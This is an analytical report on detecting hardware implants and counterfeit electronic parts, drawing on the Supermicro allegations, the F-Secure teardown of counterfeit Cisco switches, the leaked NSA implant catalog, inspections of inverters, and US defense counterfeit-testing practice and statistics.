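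Oddities like these are common on genuine boards. Manufacturers substitute parts when prices or supplies change, and they use one board design for several products, leaving some positions empty. Hudson concludes that it is very difficult for an outsider to tell which parts are intentional. With the manufacturer's design files and change records, an investigator could have answered many of these questions in minutes. An investigator could not have bought a second Supermicro board for comparison and assumed that it was clean, because Bloomberg had alleged tampering at the factory.

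D'Antoine gives a rare account of how much work this kind of inspection takes. In one assessment of an unnamed product, each motherboard had about 76 components that the team presumed to be active, and the network card had about 12 more. The team photographed each board through macro lenses and took about 500 X-ray images per board for an overview, plus about 450 of the communications port. The people who read the X-rays had 10 to 15 years of relevant experience, and the team analyzed every image twice. At a minute each, the resulting 1,900 or so readings per board would take about 32 hours, or four working days, excluding any follow-up on anomalies.

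River Loop warned that even a perfect result for one board gives no certainty about the next ten thousand from the same production line. High assurance would require assessing each board separately, but the most thorough methods, which involve opening the chips and stripping the board layer by layer, destroy the board.

### Where a factory would notice an added part

Supermicro argued that its checks made the attack practically impossible. Hudson visited a circuit board factory in Guangzhou and an assembly plant in Shenzhen, neither of them Supermicro's, and worked out which checks an implant would have to pass.

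A factory first makes the copper layers and drills the board. If an implant needed extra traces or holes, someone would have to change the copper pattern or the drilling file. Hudson expects automated optical inspection to catch either change, because a machine scans each bare layer and compares it with the design. This is a golden-reference comparison in the strict sense, and it happens while the inner layers are still visible. However, the board will pass if the machine checks it against a file that already includes the alteration.

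Supermicro says in its *CEO letter* (2018) that each contractor receives only the part of the design it needs, so one contractor's change would not match the work of the others. This protects against a single dishonest contractor, but less well against someone at Supermicro who can reach the complete design. The company says no single employee or team has unrestricted access to the complete design.

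The factory then presses the layers together. A chip between the layers would have to go in at this stage. Workers normally don't install or solder anything then, although some designs call for passive parts inside the board, so the necessary tools would look out of place. Moving probes or a fixed bed of pins then test the finished bare board's electrical connections. Hudson expects this test to detect a buried part that changes the board's conductivity, unless someone has also changed the test. Bloomberg's claim of chips between the layers is therefore the hardest to reconcile with how factories work. Such chips would also have no innocent explanation if a customer found them.

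During assembly, machines take components from reels and place them on the board. An extra or substituted part would be less conspicuous at this stage, and some factories already substitute parts for commercial reasons. One company told Hudson that without its own representative on site, the factory was certain to load cheap parts. Some companies bring their own reels of expensive components and watch workers load them. Supermicro said it had employees at its assembly contractors throughout the process and carried out several optical, visual and functional inspections. It described its X-ray scans as periodic, which suggests most boards left the factory without being X-rayed.

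Hudson also thinks a factory is a poor place for a targeted attack, because the people there usually do not know which customer will receive which board. Intercepting a shipment makes it easier to attack a particular customer, and leaked documents describe the NSA doing this.

Supermicro also argued that its boards are too complex for an outsider to add a working part. Hudson disagrees and has built a prototype, though an unreliable one, to demonstrate that a small added device could interfere with a server's management controller. Complexity also made River Loop's search laborious, so it doesn't obviously favor the defender.

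### How far an X-ray can tell parts apart

Hudson judged that X-ray inspection would detect implants between the layers, as well as active components disguised as passive ones. The metal contacts and fine wires inside a packaged chip look different from the simpler structure of a resistor or capacitor. If the surface part in Bloomberg's story existed, an X-ray would probably have exposed it, even though a camera might not have.

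X-rays would not necessarily distinguish two similar chips. Hudson's example is a pair of USB-to-serial chips, one genuine and one counterfeit, that had identical markings but completely different circuits on the silicon. Because silicon barely shows on an ordinary X-ray, the images could match even if one chip did something its owner would not want.

D'Antoine is less optimistic about X-rays than Hudson. His slides indicate that a top-down X-ray of a chip on its board does not show an extra piece of silicon inside the chip's package. Removing the chip and X-raying it from the side would probably reveal the silicon, but that is slow and damages the board. FitzPatrick thinks some larger passive parts could also contain electronics and still look ordinary on an X-ray. Hudson's judgment is therefore safest for very small parts, where there is little other material to obscure the metal of an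 active chip.

X-rays also produce false suspicions. After the Bloomberg story, some people looked inside Ethernet sockets, found unfamiliar hardware and took it for an implant. Hudson thinks most of these people had found the small transformers that many such sockets contain. Similarly, FitzPatrick notes that a package with two pieces of silicon can be a processor and its memory. Comparison with an X-ray of a known genuine socket or chip would settle most of these cases.

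### Huang's argument

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer with long experience of electronics manufacturing in China, objected to the story because the implants in it were recognizable. In a talk in early 2019, he argued that a competent implant need not look different from a normal component, according to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks work*. D'Antoine cites Huang's estimates that disguised implants would cost from the low tens of thousands to the middle hundreds of thousands of dollars, amounts a government could easily afford.

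This evidence suggests that Bloomberg was wrong but doesn't prove it. The Soviet engineers who hid a bug inside a typewriter's support bar were highly competent, yet they still left an extra coil and screw. Spies may also accept a visible part if they expect nobody to look closely.

The argument is more damaging to optical inspection than to X-ray inspection. If an implant has the same shape, color and lettering as the part it replaces, an optical comparison with a golden reference will find no difference, however good the reference is. An X-ray comparison is harder to pass because the inside has to match as well. But Hudson's two USB chips show that matching ordinary X-rays do not prove that two chips are the same.

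In *Supply Chain Security Talk* (2019), Huang makes the broader point that a device can be altered after it is checked and before it is used. A customer can approve the design and watch the assembly line, but someone can still alter the product on its way to the office. With software, a computer can calculate a program's hash just before running it and compare the result with the published value. The hash is a short number that changes if even one bit of the program changes. Huang sees no equivalent for hardware, because checking every transistor and wire would mean taking the device apart.

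A reader of Huang's blog suggested hashing a standardized X-ray image instead. In its simple form, this method would reject every genuine board, because two X-rays of the same board are never bit-for-bit identical.

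## Counterfeit Cisco switches and other added hardware

In 2020 the Finnish security company F-Secure published photographs of circuits that someone had added to two counterfeit Cisco switches, whereas nobody has produced a Supermicro board with a spy chip on it. (A network switch passes data between the computers plugged into it.) The counterfeiters apparently wanted their forgeries to work, not to spy on the buyers, so the added circuits weren't implants in the strict sense. As with an implant, though, an inspector would have had to find a part that did not belong on the board.

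### Three switches and the wrong version

*The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes an IT company that upgraded the software on its switches in the fall of 2019, after which some of them stopped working. An administrator could still log in to a failed switch, but could only read a warning that Cisco might not have made it. Going back to the old software did not help. While negotiating replacements with the vendor, the company learned that it had bought counterfeits. F-Secure then examined two of the counterfeits for signs that someone had compromised the company's network.

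The upgrade, not inspection, exposed the counterfeits. Janushkevich notes that counterfeits often run smoothly for a long time, and without the upgrade these switches might have stayed in service for years.

F-Secure compared the two counterfeits with a switch of the same model from an authorized distributor, which Cisco confirmed was genuine. Inspectors of suspect boards rarely have such a reliable reference. However, the genuine switch was version 5, while both counterfeits carried version 1 labels, so any difference could have come from the counterfeiter or from Cisco's own changes between versions.

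The first clues were on the outside of the case. On one counterfeit, the port numbers were bright white instead of gray, the text was misaligned, and the small triangles pointing to the ports had the wrong shape. A button was slightly different, and a square beside the management port was greenish instead of bright yellow. Janushkevich admits that these details are hard to spot without a genuine switch alongside. Anyone can see them when comparing the two, even with little knowledge of electronics.

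Inside, neither counterfeit had the holographic sticker that was on the genuine board. A missing sticker strongly suggests a counterfeit but does not prove it, because Cisco's *Identify Counterfeit and Pirated Products* says only that "most" of its line cards and modules have such security features. The presence of a sticker is also weak evidence that a board is genuine, since somebody could have copied it or moved it from another board.

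The main flash memory chip came from a different manufacturer on both counterfeits, though its capacity was the same. Janushkevich could not tell whether this indicated forgery, a change between versions, or a manufacturer using a cheaper part. The first counterfeit, which F-Secure called A, also had dried soldering flux around the chip, so someone had probably replaced it. A repair shop might have done this, but repair shops don't usually leave flux behind, and F-Secure found no record of a repair.

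A genuine version 1 switch would have settled several of these questions. A mismatch with the reference does not necessarily mean tampering, as Saadat Safa and colleagues caution about their electrical tests.

### Why one added circuit was easier to spot

Counterfeit A differed most from the reference. It had by far the most components and completely different Ethernet chips. Most of these differences were probably innocent, because they fitted the version 1 label. The top of the board showed nothing irregular, but the underside had a small extra circuit wired to a memory chip on the top.

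Counterfeit B looked much more like the genuine switch and had no extra object of this kind. Its makers had redesigned the board to replace the small memory chip, which had an ordinary eight-legged package, with a different chip that had 16 contacts. Someone had also removed the new chip's markings with a laser. Janushkevich sees no realistic reason to do this to such a simple part, so the attempt to hide the chip's identity made it more suspicious.

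A second chip on B had also lost its markings. The corresponding chip on the genuine board had markings, but they did not identify it. F-Secure could see that the forgers had rotated the chip on B and apparently changed its connections, but could not determine its exact function.

The circuit on A was easier to spot because the other boards had nothing in that spot. An inspector can notice that without knowing what any of the chips do. On B, the inspector has to notice that a chip in an expected position is the wrong one, and a new version of the board could also explain a new package. If B's makers had left plausible markings on a package of the usual shape, a photograph would probably have shown nothing wrong there.

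Software that counted differences from the reference would have flagged more on A than on B, wrongly suggesting that A was the more thorough forgery. The added circuit on A would have been just one of many flagged differences, including the Ethernet chips and other components. If the reference had been a genuine version 1 board, the added circuit might have been almost the only important difference on A, since A's makers do not seem to have altered the processor board itself.

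Many of B's vias near the second unmarked chip matched the genuine ones almost exactly. Janushkevich concludes that the forgers either had access to Cisco's design files or had invested heavily in reconstructing them from genuine boards. A close match in an inspection against design files therefore doesn't prove that Cisco made the board, because a forger with a good copy of the design could also produce one.

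### What F-Secure could not rule out

F-Secure concluded with "a reasonable level of confidence" that nobody had added a backdoor, a hidden way into the switch. The evidence is better for counterfeit A, because its stored operating software was identical to Cisco's and the original contents of its small memory chip matched those of the genuine switch.

On B, the data from the substituted chip looked random, apart from a short section at the start. F-Secure inferred that it was encrypted and could not analyze it further. The finding for B is therefore based on the software that the examiners could read and on B's similarity to A. This is reasonable evidence against a backdoor, because both forgeries had an obvious commercial purpose and neither showed any sign of another purpose. But nobody outside the forgery knows the full functions of two chips on B.

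Photographs were enough to find the suspicious parts on both boards, but finding out whether the parts were dangerous took electrical measurements and a long analysis of the software. Andrea Barisani, who began the F-Secure investigation, said in Help Net Security's *Investigation highlights the dangers of using counterfeit Cisco switches* that organizations cannot know how serious a modification is without taking the hardware apart.

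### Implants fitted in transit

The US government has also added hardware to other people's equipment. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article that later leaked, describes how the agency diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location. Staff there installed beacon implants, which report back to the agency over the network, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. One beacon made contact after several months. Photographs show people carefully opening a package and working at a "load station".

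This is strong evidence that interceptions took place, since the agency was describing its own work to its own staff. It is weaker evidence about what an inspector would see, because it is unclear from the article whether the beacons were extra chips or altered software, and no image would show altered software.

A leaked catalog gives more physical detail. Der Spiegel published it in December 2013, and Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2014), in *Shopping for Spy Gear*, describe it as a 50-page list of tools from an NSA division called ANT, with prices from nothing to $250,000. Many of the tools are software. The hardware includes a family of small radio boards, and NSA's *ANT Product Data*, the catalog itself, lists four sizes:

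- 16 × 16 mm
- 30.5 × 6 mm
- 31.25 × 12.2 mm
- 50.8 × 11.5 mm

These are far larger than a grain of rice, but according to the catalog, their shape can vary greatly to fit the available space. Searching for one known shape would therefore be as unreliable here as in the Supermicro case.

The implants' locations are a bigger problem for inspection than their sizes. The catalog lists implants inside USB plugs, the stacked USB and network sockets at the edge of a board, and the thick lump found on many monitor cables. All of these are parts that belong there, like the typewriter support bars that held the Soviet bugs. Another page describes a hardware implant for a particular model of HP server, so server boards were among the targets.

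The catalog lists what the agency could supply, not devices that anyone found. Some items were prototypes or still in development. Most date from around 2008, and Appelbaum and colleagues note that some of the servers were off the market by the time of publication. The NSA declined to comment, and the person who leaked the catalog is still unknown. Cisco denied working with any government to modify its equipment, but the interceptions didn't require a manufacturer's help.

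According to Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, Cisco changed its deliveries in response to the threat, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. A fake address makes it harder to pick out a particular customer's parcel. X-rays taken before and after shipping, like those NSA planned for its embassy equipment, would show whether anything had changed on the way.

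### Trackers in AI server shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced AI chips to catch people diverting them to China in breach of export controls (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, Nation Thailand, 2025). Two unnamed people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro.

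The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of the sources said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers, and said some of the larger ones were about the size of a smartphone.

The number of sources makes the report fairly credible, especially because the United States has used trackers on other export-controlled goods for decades. But Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used trackers on chips, or who installed them. Dell said it was unaware of such an initiative, Nvidia denied installing secret trackers in its products, and Supermicro would not discuss its security practices.

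Resellers evidently found at least some of the trackers, which is unsurprising if they were the size of a phone. A search limited to circuit boards could still miss one, because a tracker with its own battery needs no connection to the server and could be anywhere in the chassis. Every image of the accelerator boards would then match the reference. An inspector has to examine the whole server, including its fans, cables and empty spaces.

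Inspectors can also look for memory interposers, thin boards added between a memory module and its socket. Teams at KU Leuven and other universities demonstrated them in 2025. Chip makers such as AMD place interposers outside their threat model, as AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms.

### Radios missing from the documents

Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take such equipment apart had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese-made inverters. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall that a power company puts between an inverter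 and the internet.

The story relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo." A Federal Highway Administration note later supported part of the story. It mentioned undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems, according to another Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure*. But nearly six months after the first story, a critic quoted by pv magazine pointed out that nobody had published a well-documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit radio.

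The Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Two had communications that differed from their official documents, and the department judged both differences unintentional and harmless, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). The department said that documents often list only the communication features that are switched on. For example, a manufacturer might fit the same radio to every unit but mention it only in the manual for the model that uses it.

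These inspections compared inverters with a set of documents, and about one inverter in 15 failed to match for an innocent reason. At that rate, a check of 10,000 units would produce nearly 700 false calls. The sample was only 30 inverters, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Still, the result suggests that comparing accelerator boards with a parts list alone could produce many false calls.

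According to Nichola Groom of Reuters, the department said only that it found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions in the inverters it examined. A sample of 30 is also weak evidence against a rare alteration. If one inverter in a hundred had a malicious radio, 30 chosen at random would include none about 74 percent of the time. The department has not released its analysis, so outsiders cannot check how it chose the inverters or how closely it examined them.

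In July 2026 the US communications regulator nevertheless added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The government finding that FCC (2026) quotes is based on dependence on foreign suppliers and the inverters' remote connections, not on the discovery of a hidden radio. Inspection cannot address this concern, because an inverter with a fully documented radio would match its golden reference, and its manufacturer might still be able to switch it off from abroad.

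In a separate Danish case in May 2025, a routine inspection found unexplained components on circuit boards meant for energy equipment. Green Power Denmark, a trade association, told pv magazine that the parts should not have been there but that it did not know whether anyone had malicious intent. The boards were suitable for several uses, which could be an innocent explanation for the extra parts.

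In August, Baines (2026) reported in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* that a router bought on Amazon contained a hidden program in its firmware, the software stored in its chips. When the security company VulnCheck took over the internet address that the program contacted, hundreds of routers began contacting it, almost all of them in China. Images of the board would not have revealed the program, because no part had been added.

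### What each method should show

The table lists objects an inspector might look for. "Yes" means the object should produce a visible difference from a good reference of the same version, though an inspector could still mistake it for an ordinary part. A † marks an inference from the object's size, material or position. The other entries are based on what someone reported seeing or measuring.

Most of these objects are hard to identify mainly because neighboring parts clutter the image and genuine connectors already contain coils and small circuits. Resolution is a smaller problem. Even the alleged Supermicro chip, at about 1 by 2 mm, would span roughly 20 by 40 voxels in a scan with 48 µm voxels, the size Asadi used for a whole board. X-rays can also show what is inside a connector with a thin metal shell. If the shell has steel walls 0.25 mm thick, about 62 percent of a 60 keV beam gets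 through both of them.

| Target | Size | Location | Surface photograph | Flat X-ray | Tomographic scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added circuit in counterfeit switch A | Small circuit board | Underside of the processor board | Yes | Yes, overlapping parts on the other face† | Yes† |
| Substituted chip in counterfeit switch B | About 3–4 mm across† | In place of a small memory chip | Yes, by its package and missing markings | Yes, but not its function† | Yes, but not its function† |
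| Radio board from the NSA catalog | 16 × 16 mm to 50.8 × 11.5 mm | Varies with the equipment | Only if no other part encloses it† | Yes† | Yes† |
| Implant inside a USB or network connector | Small enough to fit inside | Edge of the board, or a cable | No† | Probably, with a genuine connector for comparison† | Yes† |
| Tracker in a server shipment | Up to about the size of a smartphone | Packaging or server chassis | Yes, with the server open† | Yes, if the image covers the whole server† | Yes, but rarely practical for a whole server† |
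| Memory interposer | About as long as the memory socket† | Between a memory module and its socket | From the side, but perhaps not from above† | Probably, from an angle† | Yes† |
| Undocumented cellular radio | About 2–3 cm across† | Inside an inverter or battery system | Yes, with the case open† | Yes† | Yes, but seldom necessary† |
| Alleged Supermicro chip | About a grain of rice | On the board, or between its layers | On the surface, yes; between layers, no† | Yes, unless a dense part covers it† | Yes† |
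| Typewriter bug | Inside a bar as long as the machine | Support bar below the keyboard mechanism† | No | Yes | Yes† |
| Altered firmware | No added part | Data in an existing chip | No† | No† | No† |

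## Counterfeit parts in the US defense supply chain

Known cases of implants are too few to show how often inspection misses one. Counterfeit parts are far more common, and the US Defense Department and its contractors continually test suspect chips against known-good ones. This is probably the largest ongoing practice of its kind, and its records give some idea of which methods detect counterfeits.

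### The Senate investigation

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2011) gathered reports of about 1,800 cases of suspect parts in the defense supply chain, covering a million parts found in 2009 and 2010. Investigators selected about 100 cases and traced each one back through the chain of sellers. More than 70 percent of these cases led to China, and nearly all the rest led to known resale points for Chinese parts. Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) applied the 70 percent figure to all the parts, but the committee had traced only about one case in 18.

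The committee published its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, in May 2012. Nextgov reported that suspect parts had reached mission computers for the THAAD missile defense system, and AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) reported that they had also reached the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. The committee blamed the department and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report counterfeit parts. Most of the 1,800 cases had apparently never been reported to the department or criminal investigators, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Counterfeit Parts* (2016).

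The million parts were suspected counterfeits, so some may have been genuine. The figure also leaves out counterfeits that nobody noticed, and it cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how many parts the military bought in those years.

### Sixteen purchases

GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how the agency's staff invented a company, with an owner, employees and a website, and applied as a buyer to three online platforms where vendors sell military-grade parts. Two platforms admitted the company, and none of the three contacted its references.

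GAO then bought 16 parts. Seven were obsolete or rare. For another five, GAO requested a manufacture date after the real manufacturer had stopped making the part. The last four had part numbers that had never existed, yet forty vendors offered to supply them. Of the 396 vendors who replied, 334 were in China, and all 16 purchases came from there. An independent laboratory tested the first 12 parts and judged every one "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. GAO did not have the other four tested, since no genuine version could exist.

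GAO's purchases show that a buyer who shops by price for an old part can easily receive nothing genuine. The results can't be extended to all military parts sold online, because GAO always chose from among the cheapest offers and mostly asked for hard-to-find parts. It also warned against generalizing from so small a sample.

### What contractors must do

Congress passed section 818 of the defense authorization act for 2012 before the committee had finished its report. The section, signed into law in December 2011, required the Defense Department to define counterfeit electronic parts and to make its larger contractors look for and report them. With some exceptions, it also barred those contractors from charging the government to replace counterfeits they had supplied. The department wrote these duties into its contracts from 2014 onward.

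The Department of Defense (DoD) policy on counterfeit parts is still in force. In February 2026 the department replaced the chapter of its purchasing rules that contains the policy, as part of a government-wide simplification, but DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) keeps the policy itself. The department applies it through two contract clauses.

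The first clause governs where contractors buy parts. If a part is still in production or in stock with an authorized seller, they must get it from the original manufacturer, an authorized supplier, or a supplier who buys only from those two. Otherwise, they may use a supplier they have vetted themselves, but they are responsible for the part's authenticity. A contractor who has to buy from any other source, or who cannot confirm that a part is new, must notify the government and have the part inspected, tested and authenticated.

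The second clause, DFARS's *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), requires contractors to run a detection system that covers 12 areas, from staff training to the control of obsolete parts. They must quarantine a suspect part instead of returning it to the seller, who might resell it. The clause applies to companies under the federal cost accounting standards, generally those with at least $50 million in government contracts, and to their subcontractors. The department leaves it out of contracts reserved for small businesses, according to DFARS's *246.870-3 Contract clauses* (2026). Two contractors told GAO that most of the risk comes from suppliers too small for the accounting standards, so these limits leave a gap.

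The clause defines electronic parts to include whole circuit assemblies, and it defines counterfeits to include parts altered without authorization that someone knowingly passes off as unmodified originals. Under these definitions, a server board with an implant could count as a counterfeit part.

### Reporting

Under Section 818, contractors must report suspect parts within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database meant to warn other buyers. A 2019 rule extended such reporting beyond defense electronics, though Inside Government Contracts' *New FAR Rule Expands Counterfeit Reporting Obligations* (2019) notes that the government had narrowed the rule considerably since proposing it in 2014.

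Reporting of suspect counterfeits has been inconsistent. GAO counted 526 reports in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, and almost half did not name the supplier. Government agencies submitted only 43, and companies could not see 29 of those. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, submitted nine. It waited for a criminal investigation to confirm that a part was counterfeit before labeling it that way, which could take five to seven years. Some contractors also hesitated to report because they feared a lawsuit if the part turned out to be genuine.

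### A laboratory's tests

Buyers who have to test parts usually follow AS6171, a standard from SAE International, an engineering body for the aerospace and automotive industries. It covers parts that nobody can trace back to the manufacturer. Each test method has its own supplement, and the laboratory chooses a set of tests to suit the risk.

Examiners usually begin with the outside of the part. They look under magnification for scratches, uneven lettering, bent legs, and a difference in color between the top and bottom surfaces. A color difference suggests that someone has sanded off the old markings and coated the package to hide the damage. Examiners also measure the package, and they wipe it with solvents to see whether the coating or lettering comes off. In one of GAO's purchases, a strong solvent uncovered a different manufacturer's name and a different part number.

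The next test, X-ray fluorescence, measures chemical composition and does not produce an image. The instrument shines X-rays on a spot, and each element there gives off X-rays at characteristic energies that identify it. Military rules require the coating on certain chips' legs, to which solder must stick, to contain at least 3 percent lead. Half of GAO's purchases had no lead in that coating.

An ordinary X-ray image then shows the inside of the package. If doubts remain, the laboratory cuts the package open or dissolves it with acid and reads the markings on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. This destroys the part, so examiners do it on only a few samples.

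Electrical tests check whether the chip behaves as its data sheet specifies. They range from a simple plot of current against voltage at each pin to a test of every function, sometimes at extreme temperatures. SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* leaves the buyer and the laboratory to decide how extensive the tests should be.

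GAO's laboratory tested the parts before AS6171 existed, but it used most of the same methods, except electrical testing. The table shows how many of the 12 purchases failed each test.

| Test | What it examines | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Surface, lettering, legs | 12 of 12 |
| Electron microscope | Fine traces of sanding or blasting | 10 of 12 |
| Opening the package | Markings and layout of the die | 9 of 12 |
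| X-ray fluorescence | Chemical composition of the legs | 6 of 12 |
| Solvent and scrape test | Lettering and surface coating | 4 of 6 |
| Stronger solvent | Tougher coatings | 3 of 4 |
| X-ray image | Die, wires and metal frame | 3 of 12 |
| Package dimensions | Outer measurements | 1 of 12 |
| Solderability | Whether solder sticks to the legs | 1 of 12 |

Visual inspection did best, but the comparison was biased in its favor because the laboratory relied partly on visual findings when it decided that the parts were suspect. All 12 purchases were also suspect, so the table contains no information about false calls. Examiners who judged every old chip suspect would also have scored 12 out of 12.

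### What X-rays compare

An X-ray image of a chip mainly shows the outline of the die, the bond wires that connect it to the legs, and the lead frame, which is the stamped metal sheet from which the legs are made. Silicon is faint, but the metal around and beneath the die often shows its size. If a counterfeiter relabels an unrelated chip, at least one of these features will probably differ from the genuine part. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) shows a genuine amplifier beside a different company's chip sold under the same part number.

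The laboratory found dies of different sizes in each of the three GAO purchases that failed the X-ray test. The vendor had mixed different chips under one label. The examiners could detect this without a genuine part by comparing the chips in a lot with one another. This helps when a part is obsolete and nobody can find a good example. However, a lot filled with identical wrong chips will pass this comparison and fail only when compared with a golden reference.

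Opening the packages revealed problems in the same three purchases and in six others that had passed the X-ray. In most of those six, the dies had markings that should not have appeared together in one production lot. Differences in die markings are far too small to show up in an ordinary X-ray of a package.

The remaining three purchases passed both tests. All were memory chips, and in at least one purchase the dies were consistent with the authentic part. The manufacturer had last shipped that part in 2003, but someone had changed the date on the chips to 2007. A genuine chip with a false date, or one pulled from scrap and sold as new, has the right die, wires and frame, so an X-ray comparison can't detect the fraud. The evidence is on the chip's surface, which inspectors can examine with cameras and solvents.

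Good clones are even harder to detect. Officials at the Navy's test center in Crane, Indiana, told GAO about copies that counterfeiters had reverse-engineered from stolen designs, much as someone copied the layout of Cisco's switches. A clone is manufactured new, so it has no scratches or old lettering to uncover. If its die size and wiring also match the genuine part, it will probably pass X-ray inspection. The laboratory then has to compare the circuit on the die with a genuine one, or find an electrical difference.

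An X-ray of a whole board would likewise accept a worn-out or relabeled chip that a technician with a microscope would reject.

### How many parts to test

GAO reports that laboratories usually inspect every part in a lot both visually and by X-ray, since neither test damages the parts, although the X-ray dose is a concern for some memory chips. They usually examine two parts under an electron microscope. For slower tests, the sample size depends on the risk. Under the defense clause, contractors must consider how likely a part is to be counterfeit, how likely the test is to detect it, and how much harm a counterfeit could do once installed.

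The first two can be put into a formula. If a fraction p of a large lot is counterfeit, and the test catches a fraction d of the counterfeits it examines, the chance that a random sample of n parts will expose the lot is

P = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If a tenth of the lot is counterfeit and the test detects every counterfeit, a sample of 29 pieces gives a 95 percent chance of catching the lot, while a sample of two gives 19 percent. For the same 95 percent chance, the laboratory needs 59 pieces if the test misses half the counterfeits, or 299 if the test is perfect but one part in a hundred is counterfeit. The two-piece microscope test nevertheless flagged ten of GAO's 12 purchases. Either most of the parts in those lots were bad, or the examiners picked pieces that already looked odd.

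Sampling works in this trade because counterfeiters, unlike spies, have to sell in quantity.

The Navy center takes a week to a month to assess a part. Its staff weight each test by its reliability, add up the points, and report the part to GIDEP if the total passes a threshold. One contractor told GAO that its routine laboratory tests usually fit within the 60 days allowed for a report. That is fast enough for a shipment of spare parts but slow for a factory waiting to assemble a product. Botero and colleagues also describe using experts to sort large quantities of parts as very inefficient and costly.

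Laboratories also differ in skill. One large contractor sent samples of defective parts to its own laboratories and to outside ones to see how accurately each identified the counterfeits. The exercise later included government and university laboratories. Each participant saw all the results but not the names of the others. NASA took part while building up its own testing, because it lacked confidence in outside laboratories.

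### The latest counts

The fullest current figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of bad parts from across the electronics industry and does not disclose who submitted them. From 2011 through 2015, it received more than 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeits, over seven times as many as GIDEP. ERAI and government officials told GAO that the number was high largely because of this anonymity, although ERAI also covers commercial suppliers.

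ERAI recorded 786 suspect or faulty parts in 2023, 1,055 in 2024 and 748 in 2025. The 2024 peak was partly due to a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported that May, as Akhoundov explains in *2025 Annual Report*. Excluding that batch, the count fell about 7 percent in 2025. About 69 percent of the 2025 entries were suspect counterfeits, and the rest failed to meet specifications for other reasons.

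Worldwide chip sales rose by a quarter in 2025 while these reports declined. Akhoundov suggests that much of the growth came from advanced AI components, which are harder to counterfeit. This is a plausible guess, but the decline could also mean that people reported fewer of the counterfeits they found. Almost half the reports came from independent distributors and a third from test laboratories, while the companies that build finished equipment supplied less than 1%. Supermicro was among the brands that first appeared in the database in 2025. An entry means that someone reported a suspect or faulty part with the company's name on it, and has no bearing on Bloomberg's story.

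The 2025 data also suggest that electrical tests miss many counterfeits. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24 percent had passed an electrical test, 12 percent had failed one, and ERAI had no electrical result for the other 64 percent. Akhoundov concludes that almost a quarter would have escaped a buyer who ran only electrical tests. Among the parts with a known result, the share is two-thirds, but that figure is probably too high for counterfeits in general, because ERAI lists a part that has failed only an electrical test as faulty, not as counterfeit.

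### Faster screening

Board assemblers want to catch bad parts on arrival, without sending each lot to a laboratory. SMT007 Magazine's *Before It Hits the Line* (2026) reports that heavy demand for components is making this harder, because receiving staff must process shipments faster while running more checks. The magazine presents power spectrum analysis as one answer. The operator applies a changing voltage to a chip's pins, and software splits the response into its frequencies and compares the pattern with that of known-good chips. A different circuit, or sometimes an aged one, should respond differently. The method leaves the package intact and tests the circuit itself, which an ordinary X-ray barely shows.

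In principle, it could therefore catch a clone that passes an X-ray. How well it does so depends on how much genuine chips vary. If a manufacturer moves production to another factory, the pattern may shift, and the test could wrongly flag every genuine chip in the next shipment. A convincing trial would test known counterfeits and genuine chips from several production runs, and report the errors for both. A high score on counterfeits alone would have the same weakness as GAO's table.

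Other developers are training software to do the visual inspection. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) lists AI-enhanced inspection on the program of a specialist conference in June. The items to be inspected are also changing, since some buyers now receive finished subassemblies instead of loose chips. AS6171 does not yet reflect this change. Das reported that, in April 2026, a supplement on whole assemblies was complete but still waiting for the rest of a general update, which is also due to cover tampering. The 2016 edition was not designed to detect tampering and could reveal it only by chance.

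### Testing or careful buying

Many people in this field consider testing a weaker protection than a record of custody. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) states, "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic". A test can find only the differences it is designed to detect. An unbroken record of custody from the manufacturer to the buyer rules out relabeled chips, recycled chips and clones all at once, if the record is true. Defense policy therefore treats buying from the manufacturer or an authorized supplier as the best strategy.

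The military often can't avoid the gray market because it flies aircraft for decades, while a chip may be in production for only a few years. It could buy a lifetime's supply before production ends, but Botero and colleagues consider it almost impossible to predict how many parts a system will need. A buyer who guesses too high wastes money, and one who guesses too low still has to use the gray market. Redesigning the equipment around a newer chip is possible but often slow and expensive.

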